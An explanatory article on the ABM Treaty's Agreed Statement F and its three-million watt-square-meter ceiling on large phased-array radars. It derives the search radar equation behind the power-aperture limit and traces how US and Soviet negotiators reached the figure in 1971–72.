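# The ABM Treaty's three-million watt-square-meter limit on large phased-array radars

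## What the ABM Treaty limited and what the radar rule said

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defenses against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it bound both countries until an American withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The heads of the two delegations also initialed agreed statements that day on points the articles left open. One of these, Agreed Statement F, covered phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically while the antenna stays fixed. The two countries agreed that, apart from listed exceptions, they would not deploy such radars if the average emitted power multiplied by the antenna area exceeded three million watt-square-meters.

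The ceiling mattered most for radars that were not part of any missile defense. The role of radars in an ABM system explains why negotiators would include an air-traffic radar in a missile-defense treaty.

Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and listed its components as of 1972, which were interceptor missiles, launchers, and radars. Safeguard, which the United States was then building, had two kinds of interceptor and two kinds of radar. Johnson, who was the scientific and technical director of the Army office in charge of Safeguard, described how they worked together in *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars*. The larger radar, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR), watched the approaches to the country around the clock and detected incoming warheads at long range, still far above the atmosphere.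 It did not guide missiles. According to the project history, *SAFEGUARD System*, the PAR site sent the paths of the objects it had found to a second site, where the smaller Missile Site Radar (MSR) tracked the targets more precisely and guided the interceptors. Spartan, the long-range interceptor, flew out several hundred kilometers and carried a nuclear charge big enough to destroy a warhead several kilometers away. Sprint, which had a range of only some tens of kilometers, was used against warheads that got past Spartan, after the atmosphere had separated them from the decoys. Its charge was much smaller, so the MSR had to steer it far more accurately.

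Computers ran all of this, and Johnson counted them as a major component in their own right. The full plan, to be carried out only if the threat required it, called for just nineteen radars, with one MSR at each of twelve batteries and seven PARs around the edge of the country.

Both governments came to think that building such systems would leave them worse off. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more missiles, with multiple warheads, to be sure that enough got through, and the first side would then want more defenses. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) quotes a June 1972 briefing in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. The available defenses were also not very good. Burr's documents include a January 1971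 estimate by Kissinger's staff that, against the worst Soviet threat they foresaw for 1979, a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more American missiles than no defense. CIA analysts had concluded a few months earlier that Moscow had scaled back its own system, probably because a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it. Kissinger initially wanted Safeguard, and told Nixon in 1969 that a complete ban on ABM systems was probably not in the American interest, so the treaty owed at least as much to Congress's reluctance and the weakness of the defenses as to the theory of deterrence.

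### Why phased arrays worried the negotiators

The State Department (1972) distinguished two existing types of ABM radar in its 10 June letter submitting the treaty to the President. The older type scans mechanically, while phased arrays scan electronically, which the department called "especially useful for ABM purposes".

The older type of radar typically used a dish, curved so that a wave arriving from straight ahead travels the same distance to the focus wherever it strikes the surface, and all of its energy adds up there. Waves from any other direction arrive out of step and partly cancel, so the radar has to turn the whole dish to look somewhere else. This limited Nike-Zeus, Safeguard's predecessor. According to *NIKE-X System*, a chapter of the same project history, each of its target radars could follow one warhead and each of its missile radars one interceptor, so ten engagements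 at once would have required ten pairs of radars. Adding pairs was impractical against an attack with hundreds of warheads and decoys.

A phased array has a fixed face covered with small antennas, thousands of them in a large radar. In the usual arrangement, described by Fenn, Temme and colleagues in *The Development of Phased-Array Radar Technology*, the transmitter's signal divides into separate channels, one for each antenna. A phase shifter in each channel delays the wave by a chosen fraction of a cycle. With the right pattern of delays, the waves from the whole face line up in one direction and form a beam. Changing the pattern points the beam elsewhere without moving the face. This takes microseconds, according to Frank and O'Haver's *Phased Array Antenna Development at the Applied Physics Laboratory*. One radar can therefore divide its time among searching thousands of directions,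 tracking hundreds of targets and guiding its own interceptors.

Johnson thought that nobody could realistically have conceived of a defense against so many objects before phased arrays existed. He was hardly neutral, since his office was building two phased-array radars. But Fenn and colleagues, writing decades later from a laboratory that had worked on the technology since about 1958, largely agree. They say missile defense required so much power, antenna area and agility from a radar that it led the whole field to move toward flat phased arrays.

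### A base for a nationwide defense

In Article I, each side undertook not to deploy a defense of its national territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The second promise also covered preparations. Under a ban on finished defenses alone, a country could have built the parts that took longest in advance and added the rest in a crisis. Large radars took years to build, whereas factories could produce interceptors and launchers in quantity once the designs existed. A country that already had a dozen or so suitable radars, whatever it had built them for, would have had a long head start.

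The State Department interpreted the ban on a base as covering ABM radars and "even ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes", if they could support a nationwide system.

The broad promise in Article I was a Soviet idea. At the end of November 1971, Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet negotiator, proposed that the agreement rule out defense of "the territory of the country". The American delegation liked the principle but was suspicious of the motive. In a cable to Washington two days later, summarized by Burr, the delegates said that Moscow might have drafted the language to counter American proposals to limit radars and future kinds of ABM system, and that broad undertakings were no substitute for specific ones. The final treaty included both broad and specific undertakings.

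Radars concerned the Americans from early in the talks. In a July 1970 declaration included in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation said that Hen House, the Soviet Union's early-warning radars, had "a significant ABM potential" because they could detect and track warheads at great distances. It warned that it would regard any strengthening of the anti-aircraft missiles around them as inconsistent with an agreement. By the spring of 1972 the Americans had a name for the wider class of large phased-array radars outside any ABM system, which they called "other large phased-array radars", or OLPARs. Burr writes that they worried the Soviet Union might build radars for tracking satellites or observing missile tests that were capable enough to serve a missile defense as well.

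The State Department's official reason for the three-million limit generalizes this. It wrote that phased arrays above a certain potential would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" even if a country deployed them for air defense or air traffic control. The argument is that a powerful enough array can find warheads, whoever owns it and whatever they say it is for. A working defense would also need interceptors, suitable computers and programs, and links between the sites. But the radar's capacity is enough to justify a rule against a *base* for such a defense.

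### Agreed Statement F

The statement is a single sentence, and its wording repays a slow reading.

The parties limited a radar's "potential", which they defined as "the product of mean emitted power in watts and antenna area in square meters". Engineers call this the power-aperture product, where aperture is the area of the antenna face. Mean power is the radio power a radar emits averaged over time. Most radars transmit in pulses and listen in between, so their mean power is far below the peak within a pulse. Fenn and colleagues give 2.5 megawatts of peak power and 100 kilowatts of mean power for the Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts. A phased array with that transmitter would reach the treaty's ceiling with an antenna of 30 square meters, since 100,000 × 30 = 3,000,000. If the parties had counted peak power instead, it would have reached the ceiling at 1.2 square meters. They had a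 technical reason to choose mean power, since mean power and antenna area chiefly determine how well a radar can search the sky.

The statement's definition does not specify which antenna's area to count when a radar uses one antenna to transmit and another to receive. Some large radars of the period did this. Johnson mentions that the PAR began as such a design, with a receiving antenna about 30.5 meters across and a much smaller one for transmitting.

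The rule barred radars "exceeding" three million watt-square-meters, so a radar of exactly three million complied. In Agreed Statement B, the delegations assigned the same value to the MSR, the smaller of the two Safeguard radars.

Statement F restricts only the deployment of large phased-array radars, so a laboratory could design one of any size and build parts of it. In Article V, by contrast, the parties promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II specifies that ABM components include those still under construction. Statement F has no such clause, so its text does not settle when a large radar being built for a purpose other than missile defense counts as deployed.

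Statement F applied only to phased arrays, so a mechanically steered dish could exceed three million watt-square-meters many times over without violating it, although other parts of the treaty might still apply. Restricting the rule to phased arrays was reasonable in 1972, given what they made possible.

Then come the exceptions. Three of them refer to articles of the treaty and two stand on their own:

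- Article III, on permitted ABM sites. Each country could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos. At the capital the parties restricted where ABM radars could stand (in at most six complexes, each no more than three kilometers across) and set no limit on their strength. At the silo site they allowed two large phased arrays comparable to the PAR and MSR then under construction in North Dakota, and up to eighteen more radars, each with a potential below that of the smaller of the two.
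- Article IV, on test ranges. ABM components for development and testing were free of the Article III limits if they stood on agreed ranges. The Americans named White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific as their own, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the Soviet one.
- Article VI, on early warning. New radars to warn of missile attack had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward.
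- Radars for "tracking objects in outer space".
- Radars that serve as "national technical means of verification", the treaty's term for the satellites, listening stations and other equipment with which each side checked on the other from outside its territory.

Article III uses the term "potential" without defining it. The formula for it appears only in Statements B and F.

Without Statement F, the treaty's articles would have left room for a country to build a very large phased array in the middle of its territory and call it an air-traffic radar. Under Article II, a radar was an ABM radar only if its owner had built and deployed it for that role or had tested its type "in an ABM mode". The owner could deny the purpose and skip the test. In Article VI the parties promised not to give other radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, but they set no measure of that ability, so they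 could have argued about it for years. The testing rule was more concrete. In April 1972 the American delegation explained that it would count a radar as tested if, for example, the radar took measurements of a target vehicle reentering the atmosphere on a path like that of a strategic missile. But enforcing the rule required detecting such a test. Statement F's basic test instead multiplied a radar's power in watts by its antenna area in square meters and compared the result with three million, regardless of the radar's purpose or how it had been used. Purpose still mattered for the exceptions, which covered space tracking and verification.

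The rule did little to restrict the United States at the time. The State Department assured the President that it would not affect any non-ABM radar the country planned to deploy.

### When the rule applied

The treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972, but the two delegations had agreed in May that both sides would observe it from the day of signature. Its duration was unlimited. A protocol of July 1974 cut the permitted ABM sites from two to one for each side and left the other obligations unchanged. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States activated its site in October 1975 and shut it down within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave. The United States therefore had no working ABM system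 for most of the time that the radar rule bound it.

Either party could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. According to the nonprofit NTI's history of the treaty, President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001 so that the United States could develop and test missile defenses that the treaty prohibited. When the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, the treaty lapsed, including its three-million limit on radars.

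## Why power times antenna area measures a radar's ability to search

The product that Statement F limits, mean power multiplied by antenna area, appears in the radar equation, which engineers use to calculate how far away a radar can detect something. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (ODonnell, 2002), a set of lecture slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives one form of the equation for tracking, where the radar already has a direction to point in, and another for searching, where the target could be anywhere in a large region of sky. A missile defense has to start by searching. In the search form of the equation, the radar's hardware affects detection range mainly through the product of mean power and antenna area.

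### Energy out, energy back

If a radar holds its beam in one direction for a short time d, called the dwell time, and transmits with average power P, it sends out energy P × d. Peak power does not matter here, because a pulse that lasts a thousandth of a second carries as much energy as a transmission a thousand times weaker that lasts a full second. Skolnik's *An Introduction to Radar*, the opening chapter of a standard engineering handbook, likewise treats average power as the measure of what a radar can do.

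If the antenna sent this energy equally in all directions, the energy would be spread over a sphere of area 4πR² at distance R, and each square meter there would receive P·d / 4πR². A radar antenna instead concentrates the energy into a beam, which increases the energy reaching a target inside the beam by a factor called the gain, G. The target therefore receives P·d·G / 4πR² on each square meter.

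The target scatters some of this energy back. The radar cross-section, σ, measures how much, as an area in square meters. A target with a cross-section of σ returns the same echo as an ideal object that catches all the energy falling on an area σ and scatters it evenly in all directions. A target's cross-section can differ greatly from its physical size and varies with the wavelength.

The echo then spreads over a sphere of its own on the way home, which means dividing by 4πR² a second time. An antenna of area A collects whatever falls on it. The energy that comes back is

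E = P·d·G·σ·A / (4πR²)²

R² appears twice, once for each leg of the trip, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the range. Doubling the range makes the echo sixteen times weaker.

Whether the radar can detect the echo depends on how much noise there is. Noise comes from the receiver's own electronics, the ground and the sky, and engineers express all of it as a single temperature, T, the noise temperature. Multiplying T by Boltzmann's constant, k, converts it into an energy. In a receiver well matched to its signal, k·T is the noise energy to compare with the energy of the echo. If the radar counted anything slightly above k·T as an echo, random noise would set off constant false alarms, so the echo's energy must be S times k·T, where S is the required signal-to-noise ratio. Skolnik puts S at between 10 and 100 for reliable detection.

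Finally, every radar wastes energy. ODonnell lists more than a dozen causes, among them the plumbing between transmitter and antenna, absorption in the air, targets that sit off the center of the beam, and plain wear (water in the transmission lines, aging tubes), which can halve the signal by itself. All of these go into one loss factor, L. At the greatest range where the radar can still detect the target,

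E = k·T·L·S

### Why gain and wavelength cancel

So far the range depends on the gain G and the dwell time d, neither of which appears in the treaty. Both drop out of the range formula when the radar must search a fixed region in a fixed time.

Let Ω be the size of the region, measured as a solid angle in steradians. All directions together make up 4π steradians, or about 12.6, and half of that lies above the horizon. One steradian is roughly a cone 65 degrees across. Let t be the time available for the radar to scan the whole region once.

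A beam that covers a small solid angle b squeezes into b the energy that would otherwise have spread over 4π, so its gain is about 4π / b. The region contains Ω / b beam positions. If the radar divides its time equally among them, each one gets a dwell time of t·b / Ω. Multiplying gain by dwell time gives

G·d = (4π / b) × (t·b / Ω) = 4π·t / Ω

The beam size b cancels out because a narrower beam puts more energy per second on a target but has more positions to visit, so it spends proportionally less time at each.

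Wavelength cancels out too, apart from any effect on σ, because it affects the search only through the beam size. For a given antenna area, a shorter wavelength makes a narrower beam (the gain is 4πA divided by the square of the wavelength). A radar with a mean power of 100 kilowatts and an antenna of 30 square meters is exactly at the treaty's limit. If it searches one steradian in ten seconds at a wavelength of one meter, its beam fits into the region 30 times, and each position gets a third of a second and about 33,000 joules. At ten centimeters the beam fits 3,000 times, and each position gets a three-hundredth of a second and about 330 joules, but that energy is concentrated a hundred times more tightly, so a target receives the same energy in both cases.

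Putting 4π·t / Ω in place of G·d in the formula for the echo, and setting the result equal to k·T·L·S, gives the search form of the radar equation:

R⁴ = P·A·σ·t / (4π·k·T·L·S·Ω)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| R | range, the greatest distance at which the radar detects the target | to be found |
| P | mean power | 100,000 watts |
| A | antenna area (aperture) | 30 square meters |
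| σ | radar cross-section of the target | 0.1 square meters |
| t | scan time, in which the radar covers the region once | 10 seconds |
| k | Boltzmann's constant | 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin |
| T | noise temperature | 500 kelvin |
| L | loss factor | 10 |
| S | required signal-to-noise ratio | 20 |
| Ω | solid angle of the region | 1 steradian |

Strictly, A is the antenna's effective area, which is usually a little smaller than its physical area because no antenna collects all the power that reaches it.

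The A in the result comes from the step where the antenna collects the echo. The transmitting antenna mattered only through its gain, which canceled. So if a radar has separate antennas for sending and receiving, its ability to search depends on power times the receiving antenna's area. The wording of Statement F left open which antenna's area to use.

### A worked example

The values in the table are ordinary but do not describe any particular radar. ODonnell uses the same noise temperature, losses, scan time and solid angle in a chart comparing civilian search radars. The cross-section of 0.1 square meters represents a small target.

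The top of the fraction is 3,000,000 × 0.1 × 10, or 3 × 10⁶. The bottom is 4π × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 500 × 10 × 20 × 1, or about 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing gives R⁴ ≈ 1.73 × 10²³, and taking the square root twice gives R ≈ 645,000 meters, so a radar at the treaty's limit would find this target at about 645 kilometers. An intercontinental missile's warhead, coming straight at the radar at roughly seven kilometers per second, would cover that distance in about a minute and a half.

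With a one-meter wavelength, the radar sends 33,000 joules into the beam containing the target and receives back about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Losses reduce this to a tenth, but that is still twenty times the noise energy, so the radar can detect the target.

For a target of one square meter and a stricter signal-to-noise ratio of about 32, the values in ODonnell's chart, the same radar's calculated range is about 1,020 kilometers. Skolnik warns that the simplest radar equations generally overestimate range, partly because they leave out losses and partly because a real target's echo fluctuates as the target turns. The search equation above includes the losses but still treats σ as a constant. It is better for comparing two radars doing the same job than for predicting the range of either in practice.

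### The fourth root

Because range is raised to the fourth power in the equation, it grows only with the fourth root of the power-aperture product. O'Donnell shows that doubling a radar's range from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers requires sixteen times the power or an antenna four times as wide, which has sixteen times the area. With the same power and antenna, the radar would have to search for sixteen times as long or cover a sixteenth of the region. Skolnik concludes that cost often limits how much power is worth adding to extend range.

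With the other inputs of the example unchanged, the product affects the search as follows:

| Power-aperture product (watt-square-meters) | Range, searching 1 steradian in 10 seconds | Time to search 1 steradian out to 645 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 490 km | 30 seconds |
| 3 million | about 645 km | 10 seconds |
| 30 million | about 1,150 km | 1 second |

Between the top and bottom rows the product rises thirtyfold, and the range does not even triple.

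The ordinary airport radar in ODonnell's worked problem has a mean power of 735 watts, against a peak of 1.4 megawatts, and an antenna measuring 4.9 by 2.7 meters. Its mean power times its antenna area is about 9,700 watt-square-meters, roughly 1/300 of the treaty's limit, and it can find a small aircraft 111 kilometers away. With everything else equal, a radar at the limit would find the same aircraft only about four times as far away.

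At a fixed range, however, the fourth root disappears, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Ten times the product lets a radar search ten times as much sky in the same time, or the same sky ten times as often. For a defense that expects hundreds of objects from many directions, this matters at least as much as detection range.

A radar at the limit could match the 1,150-kilometer range of the one with ten times its product by searching a tenth of a steradian instead of a whole one. A ceiling on the product therefore limits how much searching a radar can do, but doesn't set a maximum range, because the operator can choose how to balance distance, width and speed.

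### The same relation in the Safeguard program

The designers of Safeguard worked from this relation, and they did so in the open. In March 1970, two years before the treaty, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed Johnson's article on the system's radars, which gives it in a shorter form:

σ·P·A / T ∼ Ω / t

The sign ∼ means "is proportional to". Range, losses and the required signal-to-noise ratio are missing because the formula holds them fixed. The right side is the rate at which the radar sweeps the sky, in steradians per second. Johnson concluded from the formula, consistent with the derivation above, that average power and receiving area measure how well a radar can search, and that the transmitting antenna's gain does not matter. He added that the gain does matter for tracking.

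Johnson also explained how the relation had shaped the PAR, the larger Safeguard radar. Its power and aperture were determined mainly by the need for wide-angle search, followed closely by the need to track a great many objects at once. He wrote that secrecy kept him from being more specific, and he gave no figure for the PAR's power. His article is therefore good evidence of how the engineers thought about large radars, but it doesn't show how large a power-aperture product the job required.

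The PAR's engineers applied this relation in 1967, when they changed the radar's planned band from VHF, with wavelengths of a meter or more, to the shorter-wavelength UHF. A study had found that nuclear explosions, including those of the defense's own interceptors, would blind a VHF radar much more severely than a UHF one. But warheads return a weaker echo at UHF, according to *Perimeter Acquisition Radar*, another chapter of the project history. Because σ went down, P·A had to go up to compensate, so the engineers quadrupled the transmitter power.

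In tests in North Dakota, the finished radar performed about 4 decibels better overall than its specification, a factor of 2.5. If all of that gain had been used to extend the radar's range, the range would have increased by only about 26 percent. Some of the gain came from a more sensitive receiver, which lowers T in the equation but doesn't change the product that the treaty limits.

### One number for a treaty

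The treaty's drafters used two of the search equation's ten quantities, power and antenna area. Most of the others were unsuitable for a treaty limit. Boltzmann's constant is the same for every radar. The cross-section is a property of the attacker's warhead. Scan time and solid angle depend on how the operator runs the radar, and a computer can change them from one minute to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

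Noise temperature and losses are properties of the radar, and a good engineer can reduce them, as the PAR's designers did, but there is less to gain from this than from adding power or antenna area. ODonnell's airport radar has a noise temperature of 950 kelvin and a loss factor of 6.3, while his comparison chart uses 500 kelvin and 10. T × L is therefore about 6,000 for the airport radar and 5,000 for the chart, a difference that changes the range by less than 5 percent. Two examples from one lecture prove little about radars in general. Still, noise from the sky limits how far the noise temperature can be reduced, and the loss factor can't fall below 1, whereas a country with enough money can keep adding transmitters and antenna area.

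Limiting the product also closed loopholes that a limit on power or area alone would have left. A limit on power alone would have allowed a modest transmitter with an enormous antenna, and a limit on area alone would have allowed a powerful transmitter with a small antenna. A radar with 100 kilowatts and 30 square meters searches as well as one with 10 kilowatts and 300 square meters, and the treaty counted them as equal. Because gain and wavelength cancel, the drafters could also leave out frequency, beam shape and pulse form, which militaries prefer to keep secret.

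The American side wanted limits of this sort. A Department of Defense paper prepared for an interagency working group during the talks named "well-defined specific limits on all ABM components" as a way to increase confidence that an agreement would last. It lists an American proposal to require mutual agreement for phased arrays outside any ABM system if their power-aperture product exceeded a certain value, at that stage one million. "Power-aperture product" is the engineers' own term, so it seems fair to infer that people who knew the search equation had suggested the measure, though the list of proposals does not give the reasoning.

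The other attraction of limiting power times antenna area was that both were expensive. A limit on something cheap would have done little to stop a country from building up a base for a defense. Johnson estimated that each Safeguard radar would cost between $150 million and $200 million in 1970 dollars, plus another 5 percent a year to run. The building accounted for 20 percent of the initial cost and the power plant and its equipment for 15 percent, together more than the 25 percent for the radar's electronic components. As built, the PAR had 128 high-power transmitter tubes feeding 6,888 antenna elements on the sloping face of a concrete building 39 meters high, with an underground power plant beside it.

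Some of that expense had nothing to do with searching, because the PAR had to survive nearby nuclear explosions. The American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland had large radars without such protection. Two Soviet officers described the station in a secret military journal in 1964, and the CIA later obtained and translated the article. *Principles of the Structure of the US Antimissile Defense Radar System* (Moskovchenko and Belyanskiy, 1978) put the station's cost at $500 million. It had four detection radars, each with a mean power of 600 kilowatts and a fixed antenna 126 meters wide. Together the four would have emitted 2.4 megawatts, while the station needed 35 to 40 megawatts of electricity. Not all of that went to the transmitters, since the station also had tracking radars, computers and a staff of about a thousand, but the figures give a rough idea of how much electricity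 a station needs for each watt it transmits.

However, cost did not rise in proportion to the product of power and antenna area. The smaller Safeguard radar, the MSR, had about a hundredth of the PAR's antenna area, but Johnson noted that its building had about the same floor space. His figures support the narrower claim that nobody at the time had a cheap way to build a radar with a large product. His office had estimated costs for several quite different PAR designs, some with a few very powerful transmitter tubes and others with one for each antenna element, and the cheapest and most expensive differed by less than 30 percent.

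The derivation also assumes that the background is natural noise, which would no longer hold if an attacker jammed the radar. A larger antenna would then collect more of the jamming as well as more of the echo. Skolnik shows that in this case the mean power matters and the antenna area does not, apart from how well the antenna rejects signals from the side. The product of power and area also does not measure how precisely a radar can guide an interceptor, or what several radars under the limit could do by dividing the sky among them.

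Because range grows only as the fourth root of P·A, a radar 50 percent over the limit would see only 11 percent farther, so small violations were hardly worth the trouble. But a radar well under the limit was also not much worse than one at the limit, since a third of the permitted product still gives three quarters of the range. The equation gives no value of P·A below which a radar is harmless and above which it can support a missile defense, so the figure of three million could not come from the physics of search alone.

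## How the negotiators arrived at three million

In July 1971, the United States first proposed a threshold of one million watt-square-meters. Neither country would build a phased-array radar above that value outside its missile defense unless the other agreed. Ten months later, the two sides settled on three million, without requiring each other's consent for individual radars. Declassified American papers show most of what happened in between, but they show Soviet thinking only as American officials reported it.

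### Radars before interceptors

The treaty was negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. By the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted a draft that would let each country defend its capital with 100 interceptors. Harold Brown, a physicist who sat on the American delegation while running the California Institute of Technology, found parts of the draft very troublesome, especially the lack of any limit on the number or quality of radars. He wrote to Kissinger on 3 May. Kissinger's aide K. Wayne Smith summarized the letter in *Harold Brown on SALT* (1971), called its arguments persuasive and found no fatal weakness in them.

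Brown argued that a limit of 100 interceptors meant little by itself, since the Soviets could stockpile more and move them into place later. If they could put as many radars as they liked, of any kind, within 200 miles of Moscow, he said, they could quickly turn a small defense into a heavy one covering a radius of 300 or 400 miles. Some Americans worried more that the Soviets would upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. Brown thought this was possible in theory but not in practice, and told those who feared it that they should worry even more about large phased arrays.

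The United States was asking for four Safeguard sites at the time, but he would have accepted two, or even one, in exchange for tight limits on Soviet radars. He thought the Soviets would be interested because they rated Safeguard much more highly than he did, "especially as the infrastructure of a thick ABM system". If he was right, each government saw the other's radars as a possible base for a larger ABM system.

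Brown also worried about signs that both the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department might let the Soviets escape radar limits. He suspected that some people hoped the American public would support more Safeguard sites if Moscow then built fifty radars. He called this "poor politics and worse security policy".

### One million, with a veto

Nixon took up the question in July. Kissinger passed on the decision on 20 July in the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), which changed the delegation's previous instructions. The delegation was now to seek an arrangement in which the two countries would build new large phased-array radars only by mutual agreement. The order contains no number and no definition of "large".

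A week later, on 27 July, the delegation gave the Soviets a proposal that did include a number. *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, a Department of Defense paper from October 1971, lists the proposal's three controls. The first would have frozen the Soviet early-warning radars at those already working or under construction. The second would have confined new ABM radars to a few "modern ABM radar complexes" inside agreed areas. The third was the one-million rule for other phased arrays, which also exempted those already working or under construction.

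The paper gives four purposes for limiting radars, one of which is still secret. The Defense Department wanted to be confident that the agreement would last, to keep the Soviet Union from building a countrywide set of radars that could serve a nationwide defense, and to limit how far the permitted defense at Moscow could serve as a base for expansion. These three purposes would have supported a limit of half a million or two million just as well.

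One million watt-square-meters is a sensible threshold. It is about a hundred times the product of O'Donnell's airport radar, while a phased array with Millstone Hill's transmitter would have reached it with only ten square meters of antenna, which is small for a military radar of that power. The figure looks like an order of magnitude that somebody picked because it fell between the two groups, but that is a guess based only on the number.

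The agencies disagreed over how much to demand, and the October paper records their positions on the ABM radars around Moscow. The representative of the Office of the Secretary of Defense held that "the radar infrastructure is the fundamental element in controlling the expansion" of ABM systems, whether the expansion was secret or legal. He would allow Moscow more radar complexes, up to about six, if the negotiations required it. But he made any softening conditional on Soviet concessions elsewhere, including on large phased-array radars outside the ABM system (OLPARs).

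The State Department wanted an agreement and was willing to let Moscow have the radars that a system of 100 launchers required. It expected the Soviets to insist on at least two more antenna faces of the Dog House class. According to the State Department's *Abbreviations and Terms*, the Dog House radars near Moscow worked much like the American PAR. State did not consider a third complex with such a radar a serious problem, since the complexes' coverage would barely overlap and an attacker would need to destroy only one to open its sector to attack. But even State wanted a power-aperture limit suited to the radars' purpose. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted few complexes but would consider compromises, as long as Moscow's defense stayed vulnerable and could not grow into a thick regional one. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA reserved their positions.

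### Moscow refuses and Washington divides

The Americans made a second proposal on OLPARs on 26 January 1972, near the end of the Vienna round. Nixon's later instructions mention it as an alternative to mutual agreement, without describing it. On 9 February, during the delegations' seven-week recess, Kissinger was to chair a meeting of the Verification Panel, the committee in which the agencies argued out arms-control policy. Two of his staff, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972), told him in *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February* that the Soviets had finally accepted the idea of radar complexes and were hinting at six to eight of them. They also reported that the Americans were still pressing for a right of veto on OLPARs, while the Soviets resisted any constraint at all.

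The Soviet delegates opposed such limits in all their official statements, and nearly all of them did so in private too. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt did not report why. Brown's letter of the previous May contains one Soviet objection to radar limits in general, that they were too complex. A more obvious reason is secrecy, though no document cited here attributes it to Moscow. To get American agreement for a large radar, the Soviet Union would have had to tell Washington about it before building it, probably including its purpose and rough design. The Soviet government kept most of its military construction secret and was unlikely to want to disclose this.

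Some Americans thought Moscow would eventually accept limits on other radars. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reasoned that the Soviets were themselves arguing for controls on the radars in any defense of missile silos, so it would be illogical for them to leave all other radars unrestricted. Shchukin, the Soviet negotiator who had proposed the broad ban on territorial defense, also implied to Paul Nitze, the Secretary of Defense's representative on the American delegation, that Moscow would discuss the subject again during the recess.

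The Secretary's office wanted to leave open a later right to "hard-site defense", which meant protecting missile silos with a thousand or more short-range interceptors and many short-range radars. The Soviet Union would get the same right at one missile field, which would be dangerous if the Soviets could extend their defense from silos to cities. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt estimated that the Soviet Union might use such a defense east of the Urals to protect about 12 percent of its population by cheating in ways the United States could not detect. The Secretary's office therefore refused to support hard-site defense without strict controls on both the short-range equipment and the OLPARs elsewhere. Nitze and his staff had explored these ideas with the Soviets in Vienna without instructions, which caused Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, "considerable distress on occasion".

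The Joint Chiefs wanted more ABM sites than anyone else in Washington, three for each side, with hard-site defense at two missile fields. They disliked limits on the quality of radars and interceptors, and Odeen and Sonnenfeldt thought they would almost certainly oppose letting either country veto the other's OLPARs. The memorandum does not explain this opposition either, but a mutual veto would have let the Soviet Union block American radars that had nothing to do with missile defense. On this one point the Joint Chiefs and Moscow wanted the same outcome, so the veto would probably be easy for the United States to trade away.

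### The offer in Helsinki

On 23 March 1972, five days before the talks resumed, Nixon issued the National Security Council's *Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks at Helsinki (SALT VII)* (1972), which the State Department later published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*. He ordered the delegation to keep pressing "for now" for strict limits on OLPARs, using either the mutual-agreement proposal or the January one. The delegation was also to withhold final acceptance of the treaty's article on early-warning radars until the two sides had resolved the OLPAR question, which gave the Soviets a reason to resolve it.

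These orders also used the one-million figure for a different purpose, as a possible limit on each radar in a silo defense. Smith could explore that limit, in watt-square-meters, if the Soviets kept refusing to group the radars at such a site into complexes. Nixon exempted the four Safeguard radars at the two American sites. The exemption would have been pointless if the MSR and the PAR had both been under one million, so Washington presumably knew that its own smaller ABM radar exceeded the limit it was proposing for everyone else's.

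(A reader who looks these documents up will find different numbers in them. The online text of Nixon's orders has "106 watt-meters squared", and the scan of the February memorandum has only "10". Both have lost an exponent. The Defense Department paper spells out one million in words, and a limit of 106 would have caught every airport radar in the world.)

The Soviets shifted their position in the second half of April. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Gerard Smith (1972) told Kissinger that his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had brought a written formula on OLPARs to a meeting. The Soviets would accept the "smallest ABM radar as ceiling for OLPARs" if the Americans dropped their demand for prior consultation. Nitze, whose superiors had pushed hardest for radar limits, approved the formula.

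In February the dispute had been about a veto. Now it was about consultation, which is weaker because a country can consult and then build anyway. Perhaps the January proposal had already replaced the veto with consultation. Either way, the offer shows that Moscow would accept a ceiling on its radars but still objected to having to discuss each one with the United States beforehand.

It is not clear who first suggested using the smallest ABM radar as the yardstick. Smith wrote that the Soviets "would agree" to it, which suggests the idea had already been raised. He had also learned that Semenov had been instructed to respond to American initiatives rather than make new proposals, though this may have concerned the larger bargain over ABM sites and submarine missiles, which Smith discussed in the same message. The idea suited both sides. It gave the Americans a rationale for the limit, that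 a radar built for another purpose should not be stronger than one built for missile defense. It gave the Soviets a ceiling higher than one million and did not require them to disclose anything.

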